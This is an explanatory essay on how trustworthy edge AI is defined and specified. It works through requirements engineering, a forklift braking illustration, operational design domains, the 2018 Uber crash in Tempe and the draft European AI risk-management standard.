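# Defining trustworthy AI by design-phase goals and minimised risk, and the difficulty of specifying them

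## What the definition says and the terms it uses

Edge intelligence is artificial intelligence that runs on or near the device that collects the data, such as a phone, a car or a factory camera, rather than in a distant data centre. Researchers call such a system trustworthy when people have good reason to rely on it, and they have tried several times to define this in a way an engineer can check. *A Survey on Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (Wang, Wang et al., 2023), for example, defines a trustworthy system as one that draws on various technologies and strategies for two purposes. One is "minimizing potential risks and hazards", and the other is to "achieve the predefined goals during the design phase".

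The definition resembles the way machines are certified. The maker states what the machine is for, shows that it does that job, and shows that the remaining danger is small enough. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, which lists the law's definitions, also covers both parts. It defines a system's "performance" as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, and it defines "risk" separately. The wording of Wang and colleagues is harder to apply than it looks. They do not name the people whose goals count, and their phrase about the design phase can be read in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions about whether a system that works at release and fails a year later is trustworthy.

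### Why reliability is harder at the edge

Most well-known AI services run in the cloud, so a phone sends a request to a data centre and waits for the answer. *Trustworthy and Sustainable Edge AI* (Ding, Janssen and Crowcroft) describes edge computing as putting storage and computing power between the two, close to the users and devices that generate the data. Many products split the work between the device and the cloud. The voice assistants studied in *Towards Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (Hutiri and Ding, 2022) listen for the wake word on the device and send recorded speech to the cloud only after hearing it. Processing data locally gives faster answers and keeps more personal data out of the cloud.

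An edge system has limited computing power, energy and network access, and each limit makes reliable behaviour harder to achieve. Developers simplify a model to fit it into a small memory, and Wang and colleagues warn that a simpler model may be less accurate. Developers therefore cannot assume that accuracy figures for the full-size model apply to the one on the device. Battery charge and network connections also change from hour to hour, so a device that responds in time on a full battery may not do so on a low one.

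Sen and Dasgupta (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Edge AI* that a device with an unstable network link has to be able to operate without help from a server, and that central logs will record less of its behaviour. Its maker may therefore learn of failures late. Edge devices also tend to sit where strangers can reach them, and their built-in software may go without security updates for long periods. The usual remedies compete for the same scarce resources. Sen and Dasgupta note that strong encryption can add delay and energy use, and that backup components can overstretch a constrained device. A battery-powered sensor often has no room for the spare hardware that a data centre could add.

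Suppose a warehouse has 50 forklifts, each fitted with a camera and a chip. The chip runs a model trained on example images to detect people in the camera's view. When a person is in the forklift's path, the system must brake.

The warehouse shows why someone would accept the limits of edge computing. A wireless link can drop out behind a steel rack, and a forklift keeps moving while it waits for a remote server.

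### Harm, hazard, risk and trust

Safety engineers distinguish between the "risks and hazards" that Wang and colleagues mention together. Harm is injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and the AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In the forklift illustration, the moving truck is the hazard. A working camera reduces the risk by making a collision less likely, but the hazard remains because the truck's weight and speed are unchanged. Removing the hazard would take something else, such as a fence that keeps people and forklifts in separate aisles. A better detector is therefore not enough to "minimize risks and hazards", because it reduces only the risk.

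Trust also differs from trustworthiness. Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on something. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues that set out the vocabulary of dependable computing, defines it as "accepted dependence". Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system that make relying on it justified. Either can exist without the other. Warehouse workers who have watched the forklifts brake a hundred times may stop looking over their shoulders, whether or not the forklifts are likely to brake the next time, and a new hire may distrust forklifts that are trustworthy.

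Researchers disagree about which properties justify reliance. Ding and colleagues list ability, benevolence and integrity, but philosophers have argued over whether a machine can have the last two. Hutiri and Ding avoid this question in practice. They borrow from the political scientists Levi and Stoker the idea that a trustworthy party betrays nobody through bad faith or ineptitude. They then assume that designers mean well and treat bad faith as a problem of outside attackers, so the system itself has to be competent and resist attack. Wang and colleagues' definition fits this account fairly well, since meeting goals and minimising risks both depend on competence.

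Two periods matter for judging competence. The design phase is the time before release when people set the goals, the conditions of use and the acceptable risk, and then build and test the system. Runtime is when the released system is operating. Avižienis and colleagues divide the periods in nearly the same way. Their development phase runs from the user's first idea to the decision that the system has passed its acceptance tests, and their use phase begins when the user accepts it. They also treat maintenance, including every modification after release, as further development, which complicates the division for anything with software in it. In the forklift illustration, updating the model on all 50 chips would reopen the design phase while the fleet is operating.

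### Whose goals, how small a risk, and by when

The word "predefined" is useful because if a maker writes the goals down before testing starts, nobody can quietly lower them to match the results. But Wang and colleagues do not say who writes the goals. They mention a wide range of stakeholders whose trust is at stake, including end users, developers, regulators and the general public, but do not give any of them a part in choosing the goals.

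The AI Act defines its own key term, "intended purpose", as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider states it in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider is, roughly, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. This definition has the merit of creating a written record, but it also lets the party with the most to gain from modest goals set them. The forklift maker might promise braking for adults standing upright in good light, which is far easier to deliver than braking for people in general.

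The word "minimizing" causes more trouble, because a minimum depends on the set of options. Let D be the set of designs that the hardware and the budget allow, and let R(d) be the risk that remains with design d. Taken literally, the definition requires the maker to choose, from the designs in D that meet the goals, the one with the smallest R(d). The goals exclude a forklift that never moves, which would otherwise be the safest design. But the result still depends on D. A maker who starts with a cheap, slow chip has worse designs to choose from, and can truthfully claim to have minimised the risk while selling a more dangerous forklift than a competitor's. Nobody can check that claim either, because doing so would require comparing the product with every other design the maker could have built.

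A judge could compare the product with something more tangible, such as the warehouse before the cameras arrived. The test is then R(d) < R(0), where R(0) is the risk with human drivers alone. This can be checked in principle, but a poor detector might still pass. Alternatively, somebody could fix a limit r in advance, making the test R(d) ≤ r. Avižienis and colleagues use a limit. Besides their better-known definition of dependability, they give a second one as the criterion for deciding whether a service is dependable: the ability to avoid failures "more frequent and more severe than is acceptable". The EU's risk-management duties also depend on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Setting a limit still requires a value judgement, but makes it explicit, so people can argue about the number before anyone gets hurt. In practice, a limit is probably the best way to read "minimizing",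 perhaps with a duty to go below it where that is cheap.

The timing is also ambiguous, because "during the design phase" can modify either "predefined" or "achieve". In the first reading, people set the goals in the design phase and the system has to meet them afterwards, at runtime. In the second, the system has to meet its goals in the design phase itself, and its later performance does not count. Suppose that all 50 cameras in the illustration pass their acceptance tests, and dust then builds up on the lenses over a winter. In the first reading, the system stops being trustworthy as the lenses cloud over, but in the second it remains trustworthy because it passed its tests, no matter how many people it fails to detect.

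Wang and colleagues almost certainly mean goals that people set in design and the system meets in use. Just before the definition, they write that trustworthiness rests on a system's reliability, stability and security in its "design, implementation, and operation", and a definition that counted only test results would leave out operation. The narrower reading, in which only those results count, still describes the situation at release, when nearly all the evidence comes from the design phase. A certifier who approves the forklifts is therefore predicting how they will behave in use from tests that have already ended.

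### Four characteristics that outlast the design phase

The same survey names four characteristics of trustworthy edge intelligence, and these settle the question of timing more firmly than the definition does.

"Endogenous security" means protection that is built into the system, light enough to run on small devices, and able to adapt as conditions at the network edge change. The examples include anomaly detection and zero-trust access, in which every device must keep proving its identity, even inside the network. A designer can install these mechanisms before release, but they can adapt only while the system is running.

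Reliability covers fault tolerance and consistent performance. On edge devices it also includes speed, because a correct answer that arrives too late is a failure. In the forklift illustration, the chip has to turn an image into a brake command before the truck reaches the person, and it has to do so on every shift. Tests before release can only estimate how often it will succeed at runtime.

Transparency is partly a matter of design and partly a matter of operation. Developers can describe the source and quality of their data during design, but a particular decision can be explained only after the system has made it. Explanations also use computing power and storage, and Wang and colleagues accept that the more complex methods may slow a device down. A forklift, for example, could record data about a stop and leave the explanation to be worked out later.

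Sustainability is the least familiar of the four. Wang and colleagues use it to mean the long-term health of the system: batteries that last, algorithms that save energy, and a continuing supply of good data. Choosing low-power hardware is a design decision, but everything else about sustainability depends on what happens over years of use.

So all four characteristics extend beyond the design phase, though transparency does so only in part. They also fit poorly with the word "predefined". Wang and colleagues want them to help a system respond to new challenges, but a list of goals written in the design phase cannot include a challenge that nobody foresaw. The list could include a general goal, such as coping with change, but a tester would not know when the system had met it.

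### Other definitions, other standards of success

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards organisations, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way", without mentioning design goals. "Verifiable" here means measurable and demonstrable through objective evidence. According to the page of ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026), the joint committee behind the vocabulary, in 2019 a group collected contributions on trustworthiness, looked for their common elements, and proposed this wording for the whole committee to use. This is probably why the definition is so general. A fuller standard on the same concepts, ISO/IEC 31303, had reached the draft stage by October 2026.

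Stakeholders' expectations are hard to test against because they can conflict. In the forklift illustration, the warehouse manager expects few needless stops and the workers on foot expect never to be hit. A more cautious camera serves the workers better but causes more needless stops. ISO/IEC's notes allow the relevant characteristics to vary with the context but don't rank the stakeholders. ISO/IEC's earlier *Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020) doesn't resolve this for AI either, because it explicitly excludes specifying levels of trustworthiness. For edge systems, the EU-funded dAIEDGE project's *Report on Edge AI functional and non-functional requirements* (2025) keeps "in a verifiable way" but replaces expectations with requirements, both functional (what the system does) and non-functional (such as how fast or how safely it does it). Requirements give a tester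 something firmer to work from, but the definition still leaves open who writes them.

The European Union's 2019 expert group took a broader view. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, summarise its guidelines as requiring AI to be lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. The guidelines set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal well-being, and accountability. A forklift system that braked perfectly but recorded workers' conversations would not meet all of them. Hutiri and Ding, however, find the guidelines aspirational and hard to turn into concrete design specifications.

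The paper compares the EU's requirements for trustworthy AI with a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that sense and control physical things. NIST's five trustworthiness attributes are privacy, reliability, resilience, safety and security. The EU's single requirement of robustness and safety corresponds to four of them. Its requirements of oversight, transparency, fairness, well-being and accountability match none of the five, although some resemble concerns that NIST places elsewhere in the framework. The omission of fairness could matter even for an automatic brake, because its camera might detect people well on average but miss short people more often than tall ones.

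| Definition | Standard of success | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | The system reaches predefined goals with minimal risk and hazard | Who sets the goals; how small is minimal; whether reaching them in tests is enough |
| ISO/IEC (2022) | The system verifiably meets stakeholders' expectations | Whose expectations win when they conflict |
| EU expert group, in the summary by Ferrario and Hatherley | The system is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life | How to turn principles into design specifications |
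| Avižienis and colleagues | The service "can justifiably be trusted"; failures stay within acceptable frequency and severity | Who decides what is acceptable |
| NIST framework, in the account by Hutiri and Ding | The system behaves as expected on five attributes under various operating conditions | How to trade one attribute against another |
| EU AI Act, "performance" | The system is able to achieve its intended purpose | Whether the purpose, as the provider wrote it, was good enough |

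Performance, in the last row, is one term in a long law and was not meant to define trustworthiness. The Act deals with risk separately. It also uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses outside the intended purpose that may well result from ordinary human behaviour.

These definitions can lead to different judgements of the same accident. Suppose the maker in the illustration has promised braking for adults standing upright, and a forklift hits a worker who is kneeling to pick up a dropped box. By the AI Act's measure of performance, the system did what its maker said it would do. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, the system also met its goals, so a critic would have to argue that the maker had not minimised the risk. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the system has a problem, because the worker is a stakeholder and surely expected it to brake.

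Avižienis and colleagues offer the most precise way to classify the kneeling worker case. They say a service can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was supposed to do. The kneeling worker is a failure of the second kind. Wang and colleagues' definition does not cover such failures, because it uses the goals as the standard and includes no way to assess the goals themselves. Ferrario and Hatherley come close to fixing the problem of timing when they describe a trustworthy system as one whose functioning over time complies with "pre-defined, explicit requirements", but their description also misses the kneeling worker unless somebody thought of kneeling when writing the requirements.

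## Writing goals and operating conditions that can be checked

In the forklift illustration, the kneeling worker gets hurt even though the camera does everything its maker promised. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system should achieve, has a standard explanation for such cases. The best-known version is in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997), by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave later summarised the paper's message as saying that the environment is "the only thing" when it comes to requirements.

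### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

The model divides the relevant part of the world into a machine, which is the computer that the developers program, and its environment, which is whatever the machine has to affect. In the forklift illustration, the environment includes the floor, the racks, the brakes and the people.

The University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that condenses the 1997 paper, defines three kinds of statement. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true in the environment because of the machine. A specification also expresses a wish, but one that a programmer can implement directly. A domain assumption describes how the environment behaves whatever the machine does.

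A specification can mention only events in which both the machine and the environment take part. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) calls these "shared phenomena". For a car with automatic braking, Carnegie Mellon University's teaching slides list camera and lidar readings as inputs and signals to the engine or brake as outputs. The software can affect the rest of the environment only through causes and effects that already exist there, such as brake pads gripping discs.

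Write D for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The developers have finished their job when they can show that

D, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows from D and S together. Jackson adds that the deduction must need no further knowledge of the environment. If it relies on one more fact about the world, that fact belongs in D, where somebody can check it.

In Jackson's example, lift passengers want the car to stop level with the floor, but the software can only read a switch in the shaft and turn the motor on or off. The programmer therefore has to rely on two facts about the lift: the switch comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. Software that cuts the motor when the switch comes on will leave the car a quarter of an inch low. If the car coasted for 12 inches instead, the same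 software would stop it almost 4 inches too high, and the programmer would not find the mistake by searching the code.

### A stopping distance, dry and wet

The requirement in the forklift illustration is that the truck stops before it reaches a person in its path. Suppose the truck travels at v = 3 m/s, the system takes t = 0.3 s to respond, and the brakes slow the truck by a = 2 m/s². The stopping distance is

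d = vt + v²/(2a) = 0.9 + 2.25 = 3.15 m

The first term is the distance the truck covers at full speed before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. Requiring a response within 0.3 s to any person 4 m ahead is therefore sufficient, with 0.85 m to spare.

Now suppose the floor is wet and the brakes slow the truck at only 1 m/s². The braking distance doubles to 4.5 m, and the total stopping distance becomes 5.4 m. The device responds to a person 4 m ahead in 0.3 s, as specified, but the truck still hits that person at about 1.7 m/s, more than half its original speed. A technician who tested the device afterwards would find nothing wrong with it. A faster chip would not have prevented the collision either, because the truck would need 4.5 m to stop even with an instant response.

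The false statement is the domain assumption about braking. To stop within 4 m, the truck needs a floor that allows it to brake at about 1.45 m/s². If the maker had written that number down, the warehouse could have tested its floor against it.

The calculation also assumes that the person is standing still and is visible from 4 m away. On a dry floor the truck takes 1.8 s to stop, and someone walking towards it at 1.4 m/s covers 2.5 m in that time, far more than the spare 0.85 m. Someone who steps out from behind a rack when the truck is 2 m away was not visible at 4 m.

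"Respond to any person" is not yet a specification in Jackson's sense, because a specification refers only to what the system and its environment share. The camera and the warehouse share patterns of light, from which the system has to infer that a person is present. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) point out in *A reference model for requirements engineering* that with a learned component the specification (S) becomes informal, as the domain assumptions (D) and requirements (R) always were. Turning the phrase into requirements on data and models is a separate task.

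Aircraft have failed in the same way. van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, describes an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw on a rainy day. The serious incident that followed may have come from an assumption that a plane's wheels turn exactly when the plane is moving along the runway. Godfrey and colleagues use a wet-runway overrun of this kind to show how the reasoning breaks down:

- The requirement is that the pilot can engage reverse thrust if, and only if, the plane is moving on the runway.
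- The first assumption is that the plane is moving on the runway if, and only if, its wheels are turning.
- The second assumption is that the wheel sensors send pulses if, and only if, the wheels are turning.
- The specification is to allow reverse thrust if, and only if, pulses arrive.

The requirement follows from the other three statements. But on a wet runway, the wheels slid over the water without turning. No pulses arrived, so the software prevented the pilot from using reverse thrust when it was most useful.

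Van Lamsweerde's other example is an electronic handbrake that releases when the engine speed rises, because its designers assumed that a rise means the driver wants to set off. They had no obvious reason to study the air conditioning, but starting it also raises the engine speed. On a hot day, the handbrake could therefore release while the driver was waiting on a hill.

When the argument from D and S to R fails, Godfrey and colleagues offer three repairs: strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions or weaken the requirement. In the forklift illustration, the maker could strengthen the specification by having the system respond to people 6 m ahead, or by limiting the truck to 2.5 m/s on wet floors, which cuts the stopping distance to about 3.9 m. Strengthening the assumptions would mean fitting better tyres or having staff keep the floor dry, and someone would have to make sure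 these conditions continued to hold. The easiest repair is to weaken the requirement and promise safe stops on dry floors only. This makes the documents consistent, but it protects people only if the trucks stay parked when the floor is wet.

A valid argument can also show that a system meets the wrong requirement. Godfrey and colleagues imagine a level crossing whose gate starts to close when a train is 200 m away and takes 10 s to come down. If no train exceeds 20 m/s, the gate is always down when the train arrives, which satisfies the requirement R. They then ask whether cars and people already on the tracks have time to get off, and whether the closing gate would trap them. Checking the formula would not bring up these questions, because R is fixed beforehand.

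### Five steps from a wish to a checkable list

The model suggests an order for writing the goals. The writers begin with the people, because any requirement they overlook will also be missing from everything they derive later.

The first step is to name everyone the system can affect, including people who didn't choose it. In the forklift illustration, these are the drivers, the warehouse manager, order pickers, cleaners, visiting lorry drivers and the technician who lies under a parked truck. Asking a picker to describe an ordinary shift would probably have revealed that pickers kneel. The list should also include anyone the safety function might hurt, such as a driver thrown forward by a sudden stop.

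The second step is to separate goals that must always hold from goals that the system reaches once. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) calls these invariant and transient goals. Avoiding collisions is an invariant goal because a car never finishes achieving it. Completing a parking manoeuvre or charging a battery to 80% is a transient goal, which the system can drop once achieved. Sifakis argues that a system must pursue both kinds together, because invariant goals alone don't ensure progress and a system with only transient goals could cause harm.

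The two kinds also need different tests. An inspector can look once to confirm that a pallet has reached its bay, but "hit nobody" can fail at any time, so the written goal needs to specify a period or a number of occasions over which someone will count failures.

The third step is to make each goal measurable, starting with its vocabulary. Jackson advises building descriptions on terms whose instances people can recognise reliably, and warns that an everyday noun may not qualify. Airline staff use the word "flight" all day, but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. "Person" is similarly unclear in a warehouse, so the forklift maker has to decide whether it covers someone sitting on another truck, someone half hidden by a pallet, or an arm reaching out between two racks.

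Once the terms are settled, the goal needs a condition, an event and a result. In the illustration, "the truck brakes for people" might become: "On a floor that allows braking of at least 1.5 m/s², when any part of a person's body is in the truck's path 4 m ahead, whether the person is standing, kneeling or lying down, the brake command follows within 0.3 s in at least X% of trials." The value of X depends on how much risk is acceptable, which is a separate decision. Such percentages are usually unavoidable with a learned component, but Van Lamsweerde notes that they make it much harder to reason from specification to requirement, and that engineers have few methods for dealing with them.

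The fourth step is to record where goals conflict. Avoiding needless stops can conflict with keeping the pickers safe, and a sudden stop can throw a load off the forks. If nobody has written these conflicts down, an engineer will settle them when setting the confidence level at which the detector triggers braking, perhaps without noticing that this decides how much danger the pickers face. A useful record includes both goals, the choice made and the name of the person who made it.

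The last step is to list the assumptions and give each one an owner. Van Lamsweerde sorts them into laws of physics, which need no owner; hypotheses about the surroundings, which hold only for the time being; and expectations about what people will do, which may need training or written procedures to keep them true. Van Lamsweerde suggests questioning an assumption by negating it, searching for anything that could make the negation true, and then asking experts how likely and how serious each cause is. The table shows this for part of the forklift example.

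| Assumption (illustration) | Kind | What could make it false | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The floor allows braking of at least 1.5 m/s² | Hypothesis | Rain through open doors, spilled oil | Warehouse manager |
| The brakes work as well as in the acceptance test | Hypothesis | Worn pads or tyres | Maintenance contractor |
| People in the aisles are visible from 4 m | Hypothesis | Pallets stacked at corners | Shift supervisor |
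| Drivers keep to 3 m/s | Expectation | Pressure to finish a shift early | Fleet manager |
| Nobody walks towards a moving truck | Expectation | Headphones, habit, trust in the brakes | None |

An owner must be able to see when the assumption fails and have the authority to act. Nobody can do this for the assumption in the last row, which suggests that the system shouldn't depend on it and that the specification needs a longer detection distance. If the maker fitted a limiter, the machine would enforce the speed limit, which could then move from the table to the specification. Each row should also list the specifications that depend on its assumption because, as van Lamsweerde writes, they have to change when the assumption stops being true.

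### Templates and an untestable entry

Teams can use two existing methods for much of this work. AMDiRE, a set of templates for requirements documents in any field, focuses on what the team must produce. It has a context specification for why the system should exist, a requirements specification for what it should do, and a system specification for how it should do it. It also defines who is responsible for each document and the milestones by which the team should create and approve it. It was designed for conventional software, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.

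PerSpecML focuses on the questions a team should ask about a system with a learned component. It links 60 concerns to 28 tasks in machine-learning projects. (The paper that presented the method, *Identifying Concerns When Specifying Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), listed 59.) Each concern belongs to one of five perspectives, which cover the data, the model, the infrastructure, the users' experience and what the system is meant to achieve. A diagram shows how the concerns affect one another. For instance, if users need to know why the model made a decision, explainability becomes a concern. That limits the choice of algorithm, because a decision tree is easier to explain than a deep neural network.

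*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) proposes combining PerSpecML with AMDiRE. PerSpecML would supply the concerns, with additions from laws such as the EU AI Act, and regulators would count as stakeholders. Each concern would be assigned to one of AMDiRE's documents, and a software tool would guide teams through the process. This is a vision paper, so no trial has yet shown whether teams would write better requirements this way.

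Its worked example is a platform that screens job applications. The team meets human resources staff, data scientists, lawyers and regulators. It collects concerns such as bias and human oversight, and files an entry for each. The sample entry for regulatory compliance in the context specification reads "The system must comply with EU AI Act requirements".

A tester couldn't check this entry, because it doesn't identify which of the Act's many duties apply to this platform, what would count as meeting them or who would decide. It is a fair statement of what the customer wants and may belong in a document about context, but the team could mistake a filled-in box for finished work. To make the entry checkable, the team would have to split it by duty. For example, the Act's duty to keep automatic logs could lead to a list of events that the platform must record for every application, and an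 auditor could check a random sample of applications against that list.

The sample entry on robustness is no better. It asks for performance "under input perturbations", meaning small changes to the input, but gives neither the size of the changes nor the performance required. Heyn, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Models in Requirement Specifications for Machine Learning*, write a requirement for an industrial sensor in a "given, when, then" form that would help here. With invented numbers, the robustness entry could become:

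- Given 1,000 past applications in the languages the platform supports,
- when a tester changes the file format and layout of each one and adds up to five spelling mistakes, leaving its content alone,
- then the platform's score moves by no more than 2 points out of 100 in at least 990 of them.

This version is useful because a platform can fail it. People can also raise objections that they could not have raised against the original wording. An HR manager may say that five mistakes should count against an applicant for a proofreading job, and a lawyer may ask whether people writing in a second language lose more points than others. The entry covers only robustness, since a platform could still pass while scoring everyone badly, as long as it did so consistently.

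### What practitioners report

The surveys agree more on what practitioners find hard than on how many find it hard. The most recent, *From Obligation to Specification* (Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues, 2026), directly addresses turning law into testable requirements, using interviews with ten experts followed by a survey of 15 professionals about the AI Act. Fourteen of the 15 considered the Act at least rather important for their work, but only one reported that their organisation had fully implemented and was monitoring its internal requirements. Six relied on checklists, tables or wikis to check compliance, and nobody had automated the collection of evidence. Participants were unsure how to interpret the Act's provisions in actual projects. The 15 were volunteers from the researchers' own networks, so their answers can't establish rates for the industry. They were also already interested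 in the Act, so other companies may well be further behind.

*Evaluating RE Practices for Explainability* (2026) reports on a study at Daimler Truck in which practitioners thought aloud while they worked on requirements for explainable AI. The first results describe requirements from user feedback as vague and impossible to measure. Requirements written with structured sentence templates overlapped and were still hard to test.

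*Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), a larger survey, gathered 188 responses from 25 countries. Respondents described problems including unclear goals, customers who took little part and developers who didn't understand the business. Project leaders and data scientists did most of the requirements work, and they documented it mainly in interactive notebooks, which mix code with notes. A certifier would have a hard time finding the agreed goals in such a file.

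Written guidance for autonomous systems is also fairly recent. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) surveyed practitioners in 2019 and note in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* that guidelines and standards for developing and checking such systems came out several years later.

Vague source material makes checkable goals harder to write. *RE-centric Recommendations for the Development of Trustworthy(er) Autonomous Systems* (Ronanki, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2023) compared the draft AI Act with four sets of ethical guidelines and found different definitions for similar ideas. Only the draft Act discussed accuracy as a principle, so the other four documents would not have prompted a developer to write down how often the system may be wrong.

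*Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (2026) reviews research suggesting that developers of perception systems, which interpret camera images and other sensor data, cannot specify requirements in advance and rely on operational design domains instead.

### The operational design domain

An operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work. The term comes from automated driving, where two standards give writers a checklist of conditions. The British standards body BSI first published PAS 1883 in 2020, and the international standard ISO 34503 followed in 2023. Both group the conditions under three headings. Scenery covers the fixed surroundings, such as road types, junctions and tunnels. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity. Dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own motion.

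Most of this is easy to apply to a warehouse. In the forklift illustration, the scenery is the aisles, racks and floor surfaces; the environment is the lighting, dust and wireless signal; and the dynamic elements are people and other trucks.

The taxonomies mainly describe the vehicle's surroundings, so an edge device needs further entries for its own condition. A chip that gets too hot may slow itself down. With the illustration's numbers, the truck can still stop within 4 m on a dry floor if the response time rises from 0.3 s to about 0.58 s, but no higher. The design domain therefore needs an upper limit on chip temperature that keeps the response fast enough. It also needs a minimum battery charge if the device processes fewer images to save power. It should cover lens condition, perhaps by requiring the camera to recognise a test card at the start of each shift. It should also state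 which functions need a connection. Updates and fault reports can wait for one, but braking must work without it.

Each entry also needs a way to check whether the condition holds. A sensor can measure a chip's temperature, but the truck in the illustration has no sensor for a wet floor, so that limit depends entirely on people noticing the water. Listing a condition that nobody can observe protects the maker in a dispute but does little to keep people in the aisle safe.

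Heyn and colleagues worked with Siemens engineers on an attachable sensor that raises an alarm when an electric motor's cooling fails. The main requirement gave the operating conditions as "indoor operational environment", which could mean a cold store or a foundry. When the team mapped causes and effects in workshops, it found that a sudden change in room temperature can look like a fault, because the sensor sits outside the motor. The team therefore asked for another sensor to measure room temperature. Heyn and colleagues warn that assumptions about operating conditions often stay implicit, for instance in the choice of training data. Training a model on pictures from one well-lit warehouse limits the conditions it is designed for, known as its operational design domain, even if nobody writes them down.

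No such list can be complete because, as Jackson explains, an unlimited number of considerations may bear on any statement about the physical world, so any general statement may have unlimited exceptions. A longer list helps, but it will still miss some of what the warehouse contains, such as mirrors, steam, fancy-dress costumes and life-size cardboard figures.

Listed conditions that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. In the forklift illustration, a truck with a warm chip that responds in 0.5 s still stops in 3.75 m on a dry floor. With a cool chip, it stops in 3.9 m on a damp floor that allows braking at 1.5 m/s², which is also acceptable. With a warm chip on a damp floor, it needs 4.5 m and hits the person. Separate limits for temperature and floor would allow this combination unless the writer had calculated the worst case for both at once.

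The writer must also decide how readers should treat conditions that the list omits. Counting them all as inside the domain means the maker has promised to handle things nobody has considered, but excluding them all means the maker has promised almost nothing, since every real warehouse contains something unlisted. A workable compromise is to treat unlisted conditions as unknown and assign someone to collect them.

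### A pedestrian outside the crosswalk

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's radar had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

The car was then roughly 110 m away, travelling at about 44 mph. The formula from the forklift illustration gives a braking distance of less than 30 m for hard braking of 7 m/s², so there was plenty of room to stop. But the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and each time the label changed it discarded the earlier positions it needed to predict where she was going. It did not detect that a collision was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then held off braking for one second,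 a delay Uber had built in to prevent needless braking at false alarms.

The NTSB found that the design had made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In Zave and Jackson's terms, the developers had relied on a domain assumption that people cross at crosswalks, which is obviously false in a city. Uber was testing on public streets and expected pedestrians. An operational design domain that listed "pedestrians" would have looked complete but still missed the problem, because the false assumption was about where people walk. The goals of avoiding needless stops and braking earlier also conflicted, and the developers favoured fewer stops by adding the one-second delay.

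The missing condition was only part of the cause. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the safety operator was looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and poor supervision of its operators as contributing factors. The operator was there to catch whatever the software missed, so the test programme also relied on a person with little to do for long stretches to keep paying attention. The NTSB criticised Uber for lacking adequate ways to deal with that kind of complacency.

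## Finding hazards and deciding how much risk is acceptable

In the forklift illustration, the written goal requires the brake command to follow within 0.3 s in at least X% of trials, but nobody has chosen X yet. To choose it, the maker has to find out how people could get hurt and then decide how often that may happen. Engineers have good methods for finding hazards. Calculating a tolerable rate of injury, however, requires an input that someone has to choose because it can't be measured.

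### From hazard to residual risk

The European standard for this work, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is still a draft. Usually known as prEN 18228, it was written by CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies. It adapts the risk management that makers of physical products already use so that AI providers can comply with the AI Act, and it covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

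The provider starts from the intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and identifies hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. In the forklift illustration, the moving truck is the hazard. A risk scenario is a chain of events that brings someone into contact with it: a picker kneels beside a pallet, the model misclassifies the picker as a box, and the driver is looking at the next rack. The hazardous situation arises when the picker is in the path of a truck that is not going to stop. The possible harm is a broken leg, which the picker may still avoid by rolling clear. Writing out the chain shows where someone could break it. The maker can do little about the truck's weight, but it could add kneeling people to the training images, and the warehouse could move stock off the lowest shelves.

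In the next step, estimation, the provider assigns each risk a probability and a severity. In evaluation, it compares that estimate with its criteria for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the provider adds control measures and evaluates the remaining, or residual, risk. The draft has separate steps for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk, which makes sense because many small risks can add up to a large one. The process continues after release, when the provider has to collect and review information from the system's use.

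The CEN-CENELEC draft requires providers to set objective criteria for judging whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't set an acceptable level. A limit of "no more than 0.1 serious injuries a year" would count as objective, even though somebody had to pick the 0.1, but "the risk must be low" presumably would not, because two inspectors could disagree about whether a product met it. The order of the clauses helps a little, because the criteria come before the analysis, so a provider who follows the draft in sequence commits to a limit before seeing how the product performs.

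A 12-week ballot on the draft opened on 7 May 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2026). The German standards body's entry, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), lists a public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November, and iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. A related standard on quality management, EN 18286, was further along. The EU's Official Journal cited it in October 2026, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) describes it as the first harmonised standard of its kind for high-risk AI.

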